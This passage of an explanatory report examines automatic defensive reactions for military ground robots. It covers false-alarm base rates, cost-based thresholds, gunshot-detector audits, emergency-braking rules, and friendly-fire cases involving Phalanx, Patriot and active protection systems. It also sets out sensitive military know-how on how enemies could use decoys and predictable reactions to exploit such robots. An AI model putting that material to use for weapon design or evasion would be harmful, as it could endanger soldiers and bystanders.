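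| 1,000 hours of use | Real attacks | Reactions to real attacks | Reactions to false alarms | Share that answer a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 2 | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |
| Detector recognises 99% of attacks | 2 | 2.0 | 20 | 9% |
| One false alarm per 500 hours | 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 49% |
| One false alarm per 1,000 hours | 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 66% |
| Heavy battle, original detector | 200 | 190 | 20 | 90% |
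| Heavy battle, ten times as many false alarms | 200 | 190 | 200 | 49% |

Cutting false alarms helps far more than recognising more attacks, which makes little difference. To reach 90 per cent in the quiet area, the detector could raise only one false alarm about every 4,700 hours.

In the heavy battle, nine out of ten of the original detector's reactions are correct. But a battle also produces far more harmless bangs, such as those from the squad's own rifles, outgoing artillery and distant explosions. If these raise the false alarm rate tenfold, about half the reactions are wrong again.

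Soldiers would notice the false alarms long before they saw the benefit. A squad that used the robot in the first example for 10 hours a day would see a needless reaction every five days and an attack every 50 days. By the first attack, the soldiers would have seen about ten needless reactions and might have switched the automatic mode off.

### Choosing the threshold

Detection software usually scores each event by how closely it resembles an attack, and the robot reacts when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks.

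The right setting depends on what each mistake costs. Let c be the cost of a needless reaction and b the harm that a reaction to a real attack would prevent. If an alarm has a chance p of being real, reacting costs (1 − p) × c on average and doing nothing costs p × b. Reacting is therefore the better choice when

p > c / (b + c)

A needless stop usually delays a delivery by a minute or so. A needless shield deployment can hit someone with a panel, block a path, or draw soldiers to the wrong side of the vehicle. A needless sprint sends a heavy machine across ground where people may be standing, and can throw a casualty off a stretcher. The points below are invented, but they follow the same order.

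| Reaction | Cost if needless (c) | Harm prevented in a real attack (b) | React if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Deploy shield | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| Sprint to cover | 100 | 200 | 33% |

An alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being real justifies a stop, but neither of the other reactions. The harm each reaction could do also depends on the surroundings. If the robot's sensors find nobody nearby, a needless sprint might count as 10 points of harm instead of 100, and a 5 per cent chance that the alarm is real would justify sprinting. On a narrow road with a truck close behind, stopping could be the most harmful choice.

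A designer can use these differences to match the reaction to the strength of the evidence. For example, the robot could stop when it detects a flash, but open its armour only when the bang confirms a shot. Waiting for the bang would delay the armour by about 0.44 seconds for a shot from 150 metres.

The base rate of attacks matters as much as the penalties for errors. The next table compares three settings of one imaginary detector on a robot that deploys a shield. Each missed attack adds 200 penalty points and each false alarm adds 50.

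| Setting | Attacks detected | False alarms in 1,000 hours | Total cost with 2 attacks | Total cost with 200 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 100 | 5,004 | 5,400 |
| Middle | 95% | 20 | 1,020 | 3,000 |
| Strict | 80% | 2 | 180 | 8,100 |

The strict setting has by far the lowest penalty in the quiet area. In the battle it has the highest, because the robot misses 40 attacks, and the middle setting is best. If the robot only stopped instead of deploying a shield, the sensitive setting would be best in the battle, with 140 penalty points against 220 for the middle setting and 802 for the strict one.

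The robot can therefore treat the same sound differently in different places. Suppose the robot gives a bang a score that is 50 times as common among incoming shots as among harmless bangs. In an area where one bang in 1,000 is an incoming shot, this bang has about a 5 per cent chance of being one. Where one bang in five is an incoming shot, the chance is about 93 per cent.

One way to apply this is to lower the threshold for a few minutes after a confirmed attack, but the robot is then most likely to miss the first attack in a quiet area. This matters little with rifle fire, since the first bullet usually arrives before the robot can move. It matters much more with a drone, because the first attack may be the only one, and lowering the threshold afterwards would not help.

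Someone has to choose the points that go into the formula. For example, the designers can't set the threshold until someone decides how much risk to bystanders is acceptable to protect a soldier.

### Audits of city gunshot detectors

American police departments provide some of the most detailed public records of shot detectors in daily use. Many use ShotSpotter, a network of microphones spread across a neighbourhood. When the software flags a possible shot, a ShotSpotter employee listens to the recording and decides, ideally within 60 seconds, whether to alert the police.

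The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. The police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556. That is 9.1 per cent of all alerts, the figure given in the report, and 10.9 per cent of alerts with a recorded outcome.

In the months sampled for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, police confirmed between 8 and 20 per cent of alerts as shootings. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13 per cent) as shootings and classified 47 (5 per cent) as unfounded, for instance because of firecrackers. For the other 771 (82 per cent), they found too little evidence to confirm a shot. Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm.

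A newer Detroit study, still under peer review in mid-2026, found that police recovered at least one firearm after 13.6 per cent of 5,853 alerts between 2018 and 2022. Two of its researchers report the figure in Homeland Security News Wire's *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech*. Recovering a firearm is a narrower test than New York's, since police can confirm a shooting from a cartridge case or a witness without finding the gun.

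These percentages are close to the 9 per cent in the robot example, but they are the share of alarms that the police could support with evidence, whereas the 9 per cent is the share that were real.

### Why an unconfirmed alert may be real

In June 2023, New York officers took almost four minutes on average to respond to an alert. By then, the shooter and any cartridge cases may be gone, and the bullet may be in a wall streets away. New York's police argue that evidence sometimes turns up later and isn't counted. The auditors could not check this because the police don't collect the data.

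The report by the Chicago inspector general's office concerns what the police gained from the alerts. Deborah Witzburg, the deputy inspector general, said of the report, "It's not about technological accuracy" (quoted by the digital rights group EFF, 2021).

In New York in June 2023, the share of false alerts was therefore between 5 per cent, if every unconfirmed alert was a real shot, and 87 per cent, if none was. CBS News reported the upper figure as the rate of "false alarms". The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) also refers to false positives "nearly 87 percent of the time". Tuccille's *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them* (2026) quotes a report that puts false-positive rates above 80 per cent in major cities, and that report also appears to count unconfirmed alerts as false.

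At the opposite extreme, *ShotSpotter technology helps LE identify, deter illegal 4th of July celebratory gunfire*, a company statement on Police1, claims a "reported" false-positive rate of less than half of one per cent. That rate presumably leaves out errors that nobody reports, and an officer who finds an empty street cannot prove that the alert was wrong. In June 2023, the alerts that New York's police classified as unfounded already made up ten times that share.

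New York's contract with the company measured performance in a way that ignored false alarms:

performance = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

This formula counts every alert as a success. In January 2022, ShotSpotter sent 102 alerts in Manhattan, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed 2, for a score of 84 per cent. Another 100 false alerts would have raised the score to 91 per cent, just above the contract's target of 90. In the best month of the citywide sample, a fifth of alerts were confirmed shootings. If the same share of Manhattan's 102 alerts were confirmed, the system caught only about half of the borough's confirmed shootings in January.

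According to Smart Cities Dive, the company replied that the audit focused on the wrong metrics. But if an army chose a detector for its robots by detection rate alone, the manufacturer would have the same reason to accept false alarms.

### From a city to a robot

The audits count only alerts that a person had already checked. ShotSpotter's employees review the sounds that the sensors pick up and dismiss most of them before alerting the police. A robot that has to react within a second can't wait for this check, so with the same microphones and software it would react to many of the sounds that the employees dismiss.

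ShotSpotter also compares recordings from several sensors. New York has more than 2,000 of them. Even if all 818 unconfirmed and unfounded alerts in June 2023 were false, that would be one false alert for about every 1,800 hours that a sensor was running. A lone robot is unlikely to match this because it lacks the other sensors and the human reviewer.

Fireworks and slammed doors are less likely to trigger a military detector if it reacts only to the crack of a supersonic bullet, but bullets from the squad's own rifles can still trigger it. The calculation needs a false alarm rate for months of ordinary driving, which the tests of shot detectors described earlier don't give.

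Installation errors can cause wrong reactions even when the detector works. In 2026, the city of Roanoke, Virginia, ended its use of gunshot sensors from the company Flock Safety after crews had installed 30 of 41 in the wrong places, Tuccille reports. Someone had mistyped the addresses, for instance "Grange Ave." instead of "Orange Ave." On a robot, a microphone array mounted the wrong way round would send the armour to the wrong side after every correctly detected shot.

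Repeated alarms can also change how people treat those nearby. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found evidence that some officers perceived and treated people differently in areas with frequent alerts. If a robot keeps turning its shield towards the same house, soldiers may start to treat the people inside as enemies.

### Automatic emergency braking

Millions of cars already have automatic emergency braking, which uses sensors such as cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't. By the end of 2023, 20 carmakers had fitted it to at least 95 per cent of their vehicles for the American market, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Like the robot, the system must avoid reacting during the many hours of ordinary driving between real emergencies.

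Crash data from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, suggest that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of front-to-rear collisions. In May 2024, the US road safety regulator NHTSA required a demanding version of the system in new cars and light trucks from September 2029. It forecast that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

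The rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 100 kilometres per hour. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, but 48 metres from 100. At the higher speed, the system has to start braking when a stationary car is four times as far away and harder to recognise. A robot that reacts early likewise gains time but has less evidence to go on.

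*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule published in the Federal Register, includes two tests to limit needless braking. The car drives over a steel plate on the road in one test and between two parked cars in the other. The system passes if it adds less than 0.25 g of braking, or about 2.5 metres per second squared.

Two tests cover very few of the situations on real roads. When US regulators proposed two similar tests for heavy trucks, they wrote that the tests "establish only a baseline" and can't rule out false activations in the real world, according to the trucking magazine Land Line's *Opponents to AEB mandate point to false activation reports*.

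Truck drivers have reported needless braking caused by the shadow of an overpass or guardrails on a bend. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road. Some trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. The investigation was still active in November 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*.

A truckers' association says NHTSA was investigating 250,000 trucks, so 18 complaints are very few. Most errors probably went unreported, since few drivers write to a regulator about a brief jolt. But if each truck drives 2,000 hours a year, all 18 cases happened in one year, and drivers reported only one error in 1,000, a truck would still brake needlessly only about once in 28,000 hours, compared with one false alarm in 50 hours for the robot in the first example.

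A braking system has an easier task than a shot detector in some ways. It watches a limited area in front of the vehicle and can follow an object through many camera frames before it brakes, whereas the sound of a shot lasts a fraction of a second. Even so, the required performance has been hard to reach.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking requirement to September 2031. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, the systems had trouble avoiding collisions consistently at high speed and in poor light, according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. The proposal is not yet final.

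Carmakers sued in 2025 to block the rule. Their association says that without major changes it will make cars drive in an "unpredictable and erratic" way, Boursorama reports. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that a road safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calls the delay unnecessary and says it endangers road users. The carmakers are emphasising the harm from false alarms, while the safety group is emphasising what happens when the system misses an emergency.

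The rule doesn't allow drivers to switch automatic braking off, except in a few law enforcement cases, according to BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking*. This keeps the system working even for drivers it annoys. Soldiers need to be able to switch the robot's automatic reactions off, for instance while they load it or lift a casualty onto it, so the reactions help only if soldiers are willing to switch them back on.

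### Deliberate triggering

An enemy who knows what the robot reacts to can cause false alarms on purpose. One decoy every 10 hours would add 100 false alarms to the 20 in the first example, and reduce the share of reactions triggered by real attacks from 9 per cent to under 2. The enemy can also time a decoy for the worst moment, such as when the robot is crossing a narrow bridge or soldiers are walking close beside it. A false alarm rate measured on a test range doesn't account for decoys or their timing.

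No such robot is known to be in combat use, so there is no record of enemies deceiving one. The risks have to be inferred from how the sensors and reaction rules work.

A simple decoy imitates the sound or light of a shot. Detectors that rely on a single type of signal are the most vulnerable. The software that Wang and colleagues tested recognised most shots played through a loudspeaker, so it could not reliably tell a recording from a gun. The Colorado prototype would open its armour for anything with the right colours.

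The main defence against false triggers is to combine several types of sensor and check whether their readings are consistent. The flash, crack and bang of a rifle shot are physically related in time and direction, so a decoy that imitates only one of them will fail the check. The check can also reject a real shot if one of these signals doesn't reach the robot, so the designers have to decide how much of the pattern the robot must detect before it reacts.

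Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack would also remove many accidental false alarms. If two detectors each raise a false alarm every 50 hours, and their errors are unrelated, both will do so within a second of each other only about once in 4.5 million hours. But some events, such as a firework, can set off both a microphone and a flash sensor. If a tenth of each detector's false alarms have such a shared cause, the robot would still react needlessly about once every 500 hours. Over 1,000 hours with two attacks, if each detector independently recognises 95 per cent of attacks, the robot would react on average to 1.8 attacks and 2 false alarms.

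Police in Denver respond to a gunshot-detection alert only if it reports at least three shots, matches an emergency call, or comes from an area already known for gunfire, according to Denver7's *Denver leaders are deciding the future of gunshot detection technology*. A robot that waited for three shots would react only about 0.2 seconds later to automatic fire, but four seconds later to someone who fires every two seconds. It would never react to a sniper who fires once.

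An enemy can also deceive cameras and laser scanners. Image recognition software may mistake a picture of a person for a real person, and a laser scanner may mistake other light for an echo of its own pulse. The robot might then stop for an obstacle or try to shield a person that isn't there. The trucks that braked for shadows suggest such errors can happen even without an enemy.

Comparing the camera image with the laser scan helps, because a picture is flat in the scan and a false laser echo usually has no matching object in the image. The robot can also check whether an object moves plausibly from one frame to the next. When the sensors disagree, the robot needs a cautious default, such as slowing down. An enemy can try to trigger that default too, so it should do little harm when repeated.

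An enemy can fire real shots just to make the robot move. Better sensors can't prevent this, because the detector should report those shots, so any protection has to come from how the robot reacts to them.

### An enemy who learns the reaction

If a robot always drives to the nearest cover, an enemy who has watched it a few times can predict where it will go. The enemy could then fire from one side to send it towards an ambush or away from a soldier sheltering behind it.

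Varying the robot's response makes such plans less reliable. In the earlier example of driving to cover, the robot was in view for 3.8 seconds on the way to a wall and 1.8 seconds on the way to a ditch. Suppose the enemy can prepare an ambush at only one of the two, and that driving into the ambush is as bad as another 6 seconds in view.

| Robot's rule | No ambush | Ambush at the ditch | Ambush at the wall |
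|---|---|---|---|
| Always the ditch | 1.8 s | 7.8 s | 1.8 s |
| Always the wall | 3.8 s | 3.8 s | 9.8 s |
| Random, half the time each | 2.8 s | 5.8 s | 5.8 s |

An enemy who has learned a fixed rule will prepare an ambush where the robot always goes, and the robot then loses 7.8 or 9.8 seconds. If the robot chooses at random, it loses 5.8 seconds on average wherever the ambush is. Without an ambush, however, it loses one second more by choosing at random than by always taking the ditch. If the ditch is the only likely place for an ambush, choosing at random is better than always taking the ditch once the chance of an ambush there exceeds one third.

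Random movement also makes the robot harder for its own squad to predict. The robot should therefore vary its route only within an area that the soldiers know to keep clear. A robot acting as a shield can vary its movement less, because its armour has to face the attacker.

An enemy can endanger a robot by triggering it repeatedly, even if each reaction is harmless on its own. A supply robot driving 2 kilometres at 1.5 metres per second needs about 22 minutes. If decoys make it stop for one minute after every two minutes of driving, the trip takes about 33 minutes, which gives drones about 11 more minutes to find it.

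Limiting the robot to, for example, three automatic stops in ten minutes would limit the delay. But if the reaction then switches off completely, the enemy can use decoys to reach the limit and then attack. It is safer for the robot to switch to a reaction that is harder to exploit. A shielding robot could leave its armour panels open after the third alarm, so that the people behind it stay covered and further decoys do not make the panels move.

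## What harm can an automatic defence do to the people near it?

A ground robot can injure people even when it has correctly detected an attack. Soldiers under fire also move unpredictably, and many drop to the ground. The Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, an account of the 1991 Gulf War, describes infantrymen who got out of a damaged Bradley, a tracked troop carrier, and lay down beside it because they believed the enemy was shooting at them. A robot that sped off at such a moment could run over people lying next to its tracks, who could not jump aside and might be too low for its sensors to detect.

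A 900-kilogram vehicle that accelerates from rest at 3 metres per second squared hits someone one metre away at about 2.4 metres per second. In the open, the impact knocks the person over. If there is a wall behind them, their body may absorb most of the vehicle's energy, about 2,700 joules. Stopping the vehicle within 20 centimetres takes an average force of 13,500 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.4 tonnes, and more if the motors are still pushing. Turning on the spot is also dangerous. At 90 degrees per second, the end of an armour panel 1.5 metres from the centre also moves at about 2.4 metres per second.

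Even a correctly placed shield can block a soldier's view, return fire or way out. At one metre from the soldier's eyes, a shield 1.5 metres wide covers 74 degrees of the view, in the direction of the attacker. Unless the armour is transparent or has gaps, the soldier can't see the attacker or shoot back. A robot that parks against the rear door of a troop carrier to protect it also traps the people inside, who may need to get out quickly. In one Bradley in 1991, fire spread so fast that rescuers had to give up.

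### Drawing fire and scattering fragments

A robot that suddenly moves or opens its armour attracts attention, and shots aimed at it can hit people nearby. In 1991, American tanks fired on a Bradley by mistake, and fragments hit a soldier walking about 6 metres in front of it. Two of the rounds went through the Bradley and into another parked 6 metres away. Tank rounds are far more powerful than rifle bullets, but rockets and drone warheads also throw fragments that far.

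Unexpected movement can also confuse the robot's own side. According to the Department of Defense, one American tank was heading in a different direction from the rest of its company, which may have contributed to other crews mistaking it for an enemy. Crews could make the same mistake about a robot that dashes out of formation at night.

In another case from the same war, a platoon sergeant did much what a shielding robot would do, parking his Bradley between the enemy and a damaged vehicle to cover the crew's escape. Two American tank rounds hit the Bradley, killing its driver and wounding the sergeant and the gunner. A robot would have had no driver to lose, which is a strong argument for using one to shield people, but anyone sheltering behind it would still have been in danger from rounds that passed through.

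Armour that stops a bullet can still endanger people beside it. A rifle bullet that hits hard steel head-on usually breaks up, and the pieces fly off almost parallel to the surface. They may hit a soldier leaning past the edge to shoot, though someone directly behind the plate is safe from them. Angled panels, such as those on the Colorado prototype, are more likely to send the bullet sideways in one piece. A softer layer over the steel can catch fragments, but it adds weight.

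A supply robot full of ammunition is poor cover, however thick its armour, because a hit can set off the cargo. When a tank round hit one Bradley in 1991, an anti-tank weapon stored inside exploded, killing one soldier and wounding five.

### When the robot dodges and uncovers someone

If a soldier is sheltering behind the robot, the robot leaves the soldier unprotected when it moves out of the line of fire. The dodging robots described earlier learned only to avoid being hit themselves, so nothing in their training would make them stay to shield someone.

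One way to resolve the conflict is to compare the harm in each case. The robot should stay if

(P₁ − P₀) × H > (R₀ − R₁) × L

where P is the chance that the attack injures the person, R is the chance that it destroys the robot, H is the harm of an injury and L is the loss of the robot. The subscript 0 means that the robot stays and 1 that it leaves. Suppose leaving raises the person's risk from 10 to 50 per cent and lowers the robot's from 30 to 10 per cent. The robot should then stay unless losing it would be more than twice as bad as the injury.

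Since few commanders would value a robot that highly, a designer might program it in advance to stay whenever anyone is behind it. This rule is simple and soldiers can rely on it, but it fails when the robot itself attracts the danger. If an FPV drone is flying at the robot, staying means the drone explodes near the person, while driving off may draw it away. The following invented figures show how much the type of attack matters.

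| Attack | Risk to the person if the robot stays | Risk to the person if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle fire at a soldier behind the robot | 10% | 50% |
| FPV drone flying at the robot | 60% | 10% |

In ten attacks, seven with rifles and three with drones, a robot that always stays would allow 2.5 injuries on average, and one that always leaves would allow 3.8. Once drones make up more than 44 per cent of attacks, always leaving would allow fewer injuries. So a priority that suits a patrol under rifle fire could be wrong in Ukraine.

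A robot that stayed under rifle fire and left when drones attacked would reduce the average to 1.0 injury. If it confused the two in one case out of ten, the average would rise to 1.4, which is still much better than either fixed rule. But soldiers would find it harder to predict whether the robot shielding them was about to drive away.

A rule that the robot must protect people before itself doesn't resolve every case. If the robot is carrying a casualty and a medic is crouching behind it, driving to cover protects the casualty but exposes the medic. An enemy who knows the rule can also fire a few shots near a soldier to keep the robot in place, then attack it with a drone. A robot that stays may also be disabled early, and although its armour would still give cover where it stopped, it could no longer follow anyone who had to move.

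### The Phalanx accidents

No army has published experience with a ground robot that makes such choices in combat. Navies, however, have long used Phalanx, an automatic defence that must react within seconds. It is a ship's gun with its own radar that can find, follow and shoot at an approaching missile. Early versions fired 3,000 rounds a minute.

On 25 February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri was off the coast of Kuwait with other American and British warships when it released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to mislead missiles. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, 3 to 5 kilometres away, was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit the Missouri. One went through a wall and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

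The Department of Defense says this happened during a real attack, in which a British ship shot down an Iraqi missile, and calls the burst a malfunction. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later, after the crew of another ship mistook smoke from an oil well for a missile launch. In both versions, one ship's defence triggered another's. At 50 rounds a second, Jarrett's crew had almost no chance to stop a short burst once it began. They could have prevented it by keeping the gun out of automatic mode while a friendly ship was in range, but they might then have reacted too slowly to a real missile. The Department's account does not mention any change to the gun or its rules.

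On 4 June 1996, an American A-6E attack aircraft was towing a practice target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri when the ship's Phalanx locked onto the aircraft instead of the target and shot it down. Both airmen ejected, and the destroyer's crew rescued them. Officials first suspected a mechanical fault, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). The newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that the Japanese inquiry instead found that the gunnery officer had ordered the crew to fire before contacting the aircraft to confirm its position. The inquiry also faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake.

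The time the crew had is uncertain because officials disagreed about the length of the towing cable. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports a length of about 4 kilometres from American officials and 100 metres from a Japanese official. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, or about 175 metres per second, the target would have followed 23 seconds behind the aircraft on the longer cable but only 0.6 seconds behind on the shorter one. Waiting for the aircraft to pass would have been easy with the longer cable, but with the shorter one even a small error in timing or tracking could have been fatal.

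The two countries halted live firing by the ships during the investigation. The Japanese navy also stopped firing its Phalanx guns for a time, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Japan's Third Aegis Destroyer Sees Many Firsts* (1998). Later versions of Phalanx have infrared and ordinary cameras that let the crew see what the gun is aiming at. The War Zone notes that this helps prevent friendly fire, although the cameras are also used to attack surface targets.

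Leaving the automatic mode off can also be dangerous. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The captain said his crew normally kept the Phalanx gun in manual mode because it might otherwise shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. It is unknown whether the gun would have stopped the missiles in automatic mode.

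### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot, an American ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq. An operator has to authorise every shot in its semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several errors that had to combine. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of just those Iraq had, so the Tornado's normal descent fitted them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without warning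 the crew. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal, partly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The operators launched the missile in what they believed was self-defence. They had about one minute to decide, although *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives them less than 10 seconds. The difference matters because a crew can check a classification in a minute but hardly in a few seconds. If the operators had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. US Central Command found no negligence by the operators, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

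After this loss, commanders tried to add a human check. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that they left Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire at once. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and hit it, killing the pilot.

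By contrast, in Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Two batteries and the centre had all mistaken the aircraft for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could still have aborted the shot after launch. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

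The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and none caused damage or casualties. But allied aircraft flew 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, and two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units hit allies. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. A defence can also draw friendly fire, as when an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

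The changes after 2003 affected the machine, its crews and the aircraft:

- The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a control station after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every type of transponder failure.
- The US Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.
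- The U.S. Army changed hardware, software and procedures, and trainers began to teach crews to question the computer's classification.

The Air Force restriction reduced the risk to aircraft, but a commander elsewhere often can't approve a shot at a ballistic missile in time. Hawley reports that crews still made errors like those of 2003 far too often in a 2006 test of new software. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the operators' training had not covered this. Such mistakes have continued with newer equipment. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

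### Active protection systems and soldiers on foot

An active protection system is mounted on a vehicle and intercepts its targets much closer to people than a Patriot battery usually does. A computer predicts the incoming rocket's path, and a launcher fires a blast or a burst of metal to destroy the rocket. A rocket averaging 200 metres per second covers 100 metres in half a second, so the crew can't approve each interception.

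A successful interception creates fragments from the rocket and from whatever destroyed it. If 1,000 fragments fly out evenly in all directions, a standing soldier with half a square metre of body exposed has about an 80 per cent chance of being hit at least once at 5 metres, 33 per cent at 10 metres and 9 per cent at 20 metres. Real systems concentrate the fragments in some directions, so one side of the vehicle may be much more dangerous than another.

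Without the system, a rocket can also explode close to the soldiers and hit them with fragments. An interception may therefore lower their overall risk, but it can injure people on one side of a vehicle to protect those inside.

Designers can reduce the danger by destroying the rocket very close to the vehicle. European Security & Defence's *Active protection systems* (2024) describes a system that does this with charges that fire up and down, so that fewer people are in the line of fire. The system is also meant to make the warhead burn instead of detonating. But intercepting the rocket so close to the vehicle leaves more debris for the armour to stop. Army Technology reports Rheinmetall's claim that its StrikeShield also limits harm to bystanders. Alternatively, crews can keep infantry at a distance, or accept a greater risk from rockets by switching the system off while soldiers work beside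 the vehicle.

The danger to bystanders has slowed adoption. At a 2006 hearing, a member of the U.S. House of Representatives said the Army and a Pentagon procurement office had advised against further tests of the Israeli system Trophy because of technical problems and collateral damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (2016) still raised the question of whether existing systems were safe enough to use.

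The US Army tested Trophy on Abrams tanks, Iron Fist on Bradleys and Iron Curtain on Strykers, which are wheeled troop carriers. *Active Protection Systems (APS) Program*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), warns that a successful interception can still damage the vehicle or injure its crew. Defense Daily adds that the Army did not use combat-equipped vehicles or realistic scenarios, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen on a street with infantry on both sides.

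In 2023, DOT&E found that Trophy intercepted threats effectively, except at certain ranges and in certain types of engagement. It also found that the armour of an Abrams adequately protects the crew from the debris, but soldiers outside don't have that protection. The details are in two classified reports, and the public summaries give no injury rate for people on foot.

Active protection systems have had more trouble on lighter vehicles. DOT&E reports that Iron Fist improved after 2018 but still had problems with effectiveness on the Bradley, which carries infantry who get out and fight beside it. DOT&E also reports that Iron Curtain added about 2.6 tonnes to a Stryker. The Army evaluated three systems for the Stryker and chose none. Interest is still high. In August 2025, Japan's defence ministry published plans to equip its Type 10 tanks with active protection and selected Trophy, Iron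 Fist and StrikeShield for evaluation.

### Accidents with military ground robots

Few injuries or uncontrolled movements involving military ground robots are on public record. The best-known case involves SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a machine gun that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007. Press reports the following year described three unintended movements, all in tests before the Army certified the robot as safe. A loose wire caused one, and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, the robot's motor overheated and shut down after two and a half hours on a slope, and the robot slid backwards. The reports mentioned no injuries.

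This short record does not show that such robots are safe beside infantry, because armies rarely publish minor accidents and most ground robots so far have been slow and remotely controlled. A robot that drives fast on its own would expose people to a different risk.

A robot that only drives and shields people can't shoot down an aircraft. But it has even less time to act than the Patriot crews had, and the soldiers beside it also depend on its classification. If its armour turns left, they will probably assume the shots came from the left and may report this to others. If the first robot was wrong, a second robot that treats their report as independent confirmation would repeat the mistake, much as the Patriot batteries reinforced each other's errors.

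Releasing a robot's parking brake is also closely parallel to the order to ready the launchers. If a robot in automatic mode detects an attack while its brake is on, a soldier who then releases the brake to push the robot aside could set off the sprint that the brake had delayed.

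## How can the reaction be limited and tested?

Factories also have to keep moving machines from hitting the people beside them, and one of their main methods is a minimum distance. The robot may keep moving only while it could still stop before a person walking towards it arrives. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, calls this the protective separation distance. As *Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains, it applies to every hazardous moving part, so on a shielding robot it would start at the tip of the armour panel. The distance is

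S = w × (r + s) + v × r + b + m

Here w is the person's speed, v the robot's speed, r the robot's reaction time, s its stopping time and b its braking distance. The margin m allows for errors in the measured positions and for an arm or leg that reaches into the monitored area before the sensors detect it.

If nothing measures the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second. A ground robot that drives at 3 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 1.2 seconds to stop, including one second of braking. In that time, the person walks 1.92 metres, while the robot covers 0.6 metres before it starts to brake and 1.5 metres while braking. The required separation is therefore about 4 metres before any margin.

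An industrial arm needs far less. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 24 centimetres before margins for an arm that moves at 5 metres per second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in a tenth of a second. This looks too low, because it allows only 5 centimetres for braking, and braking steadily over a tenth of a second would take 25. Allowing 25 centimetres for braking still brings the total to only 44.

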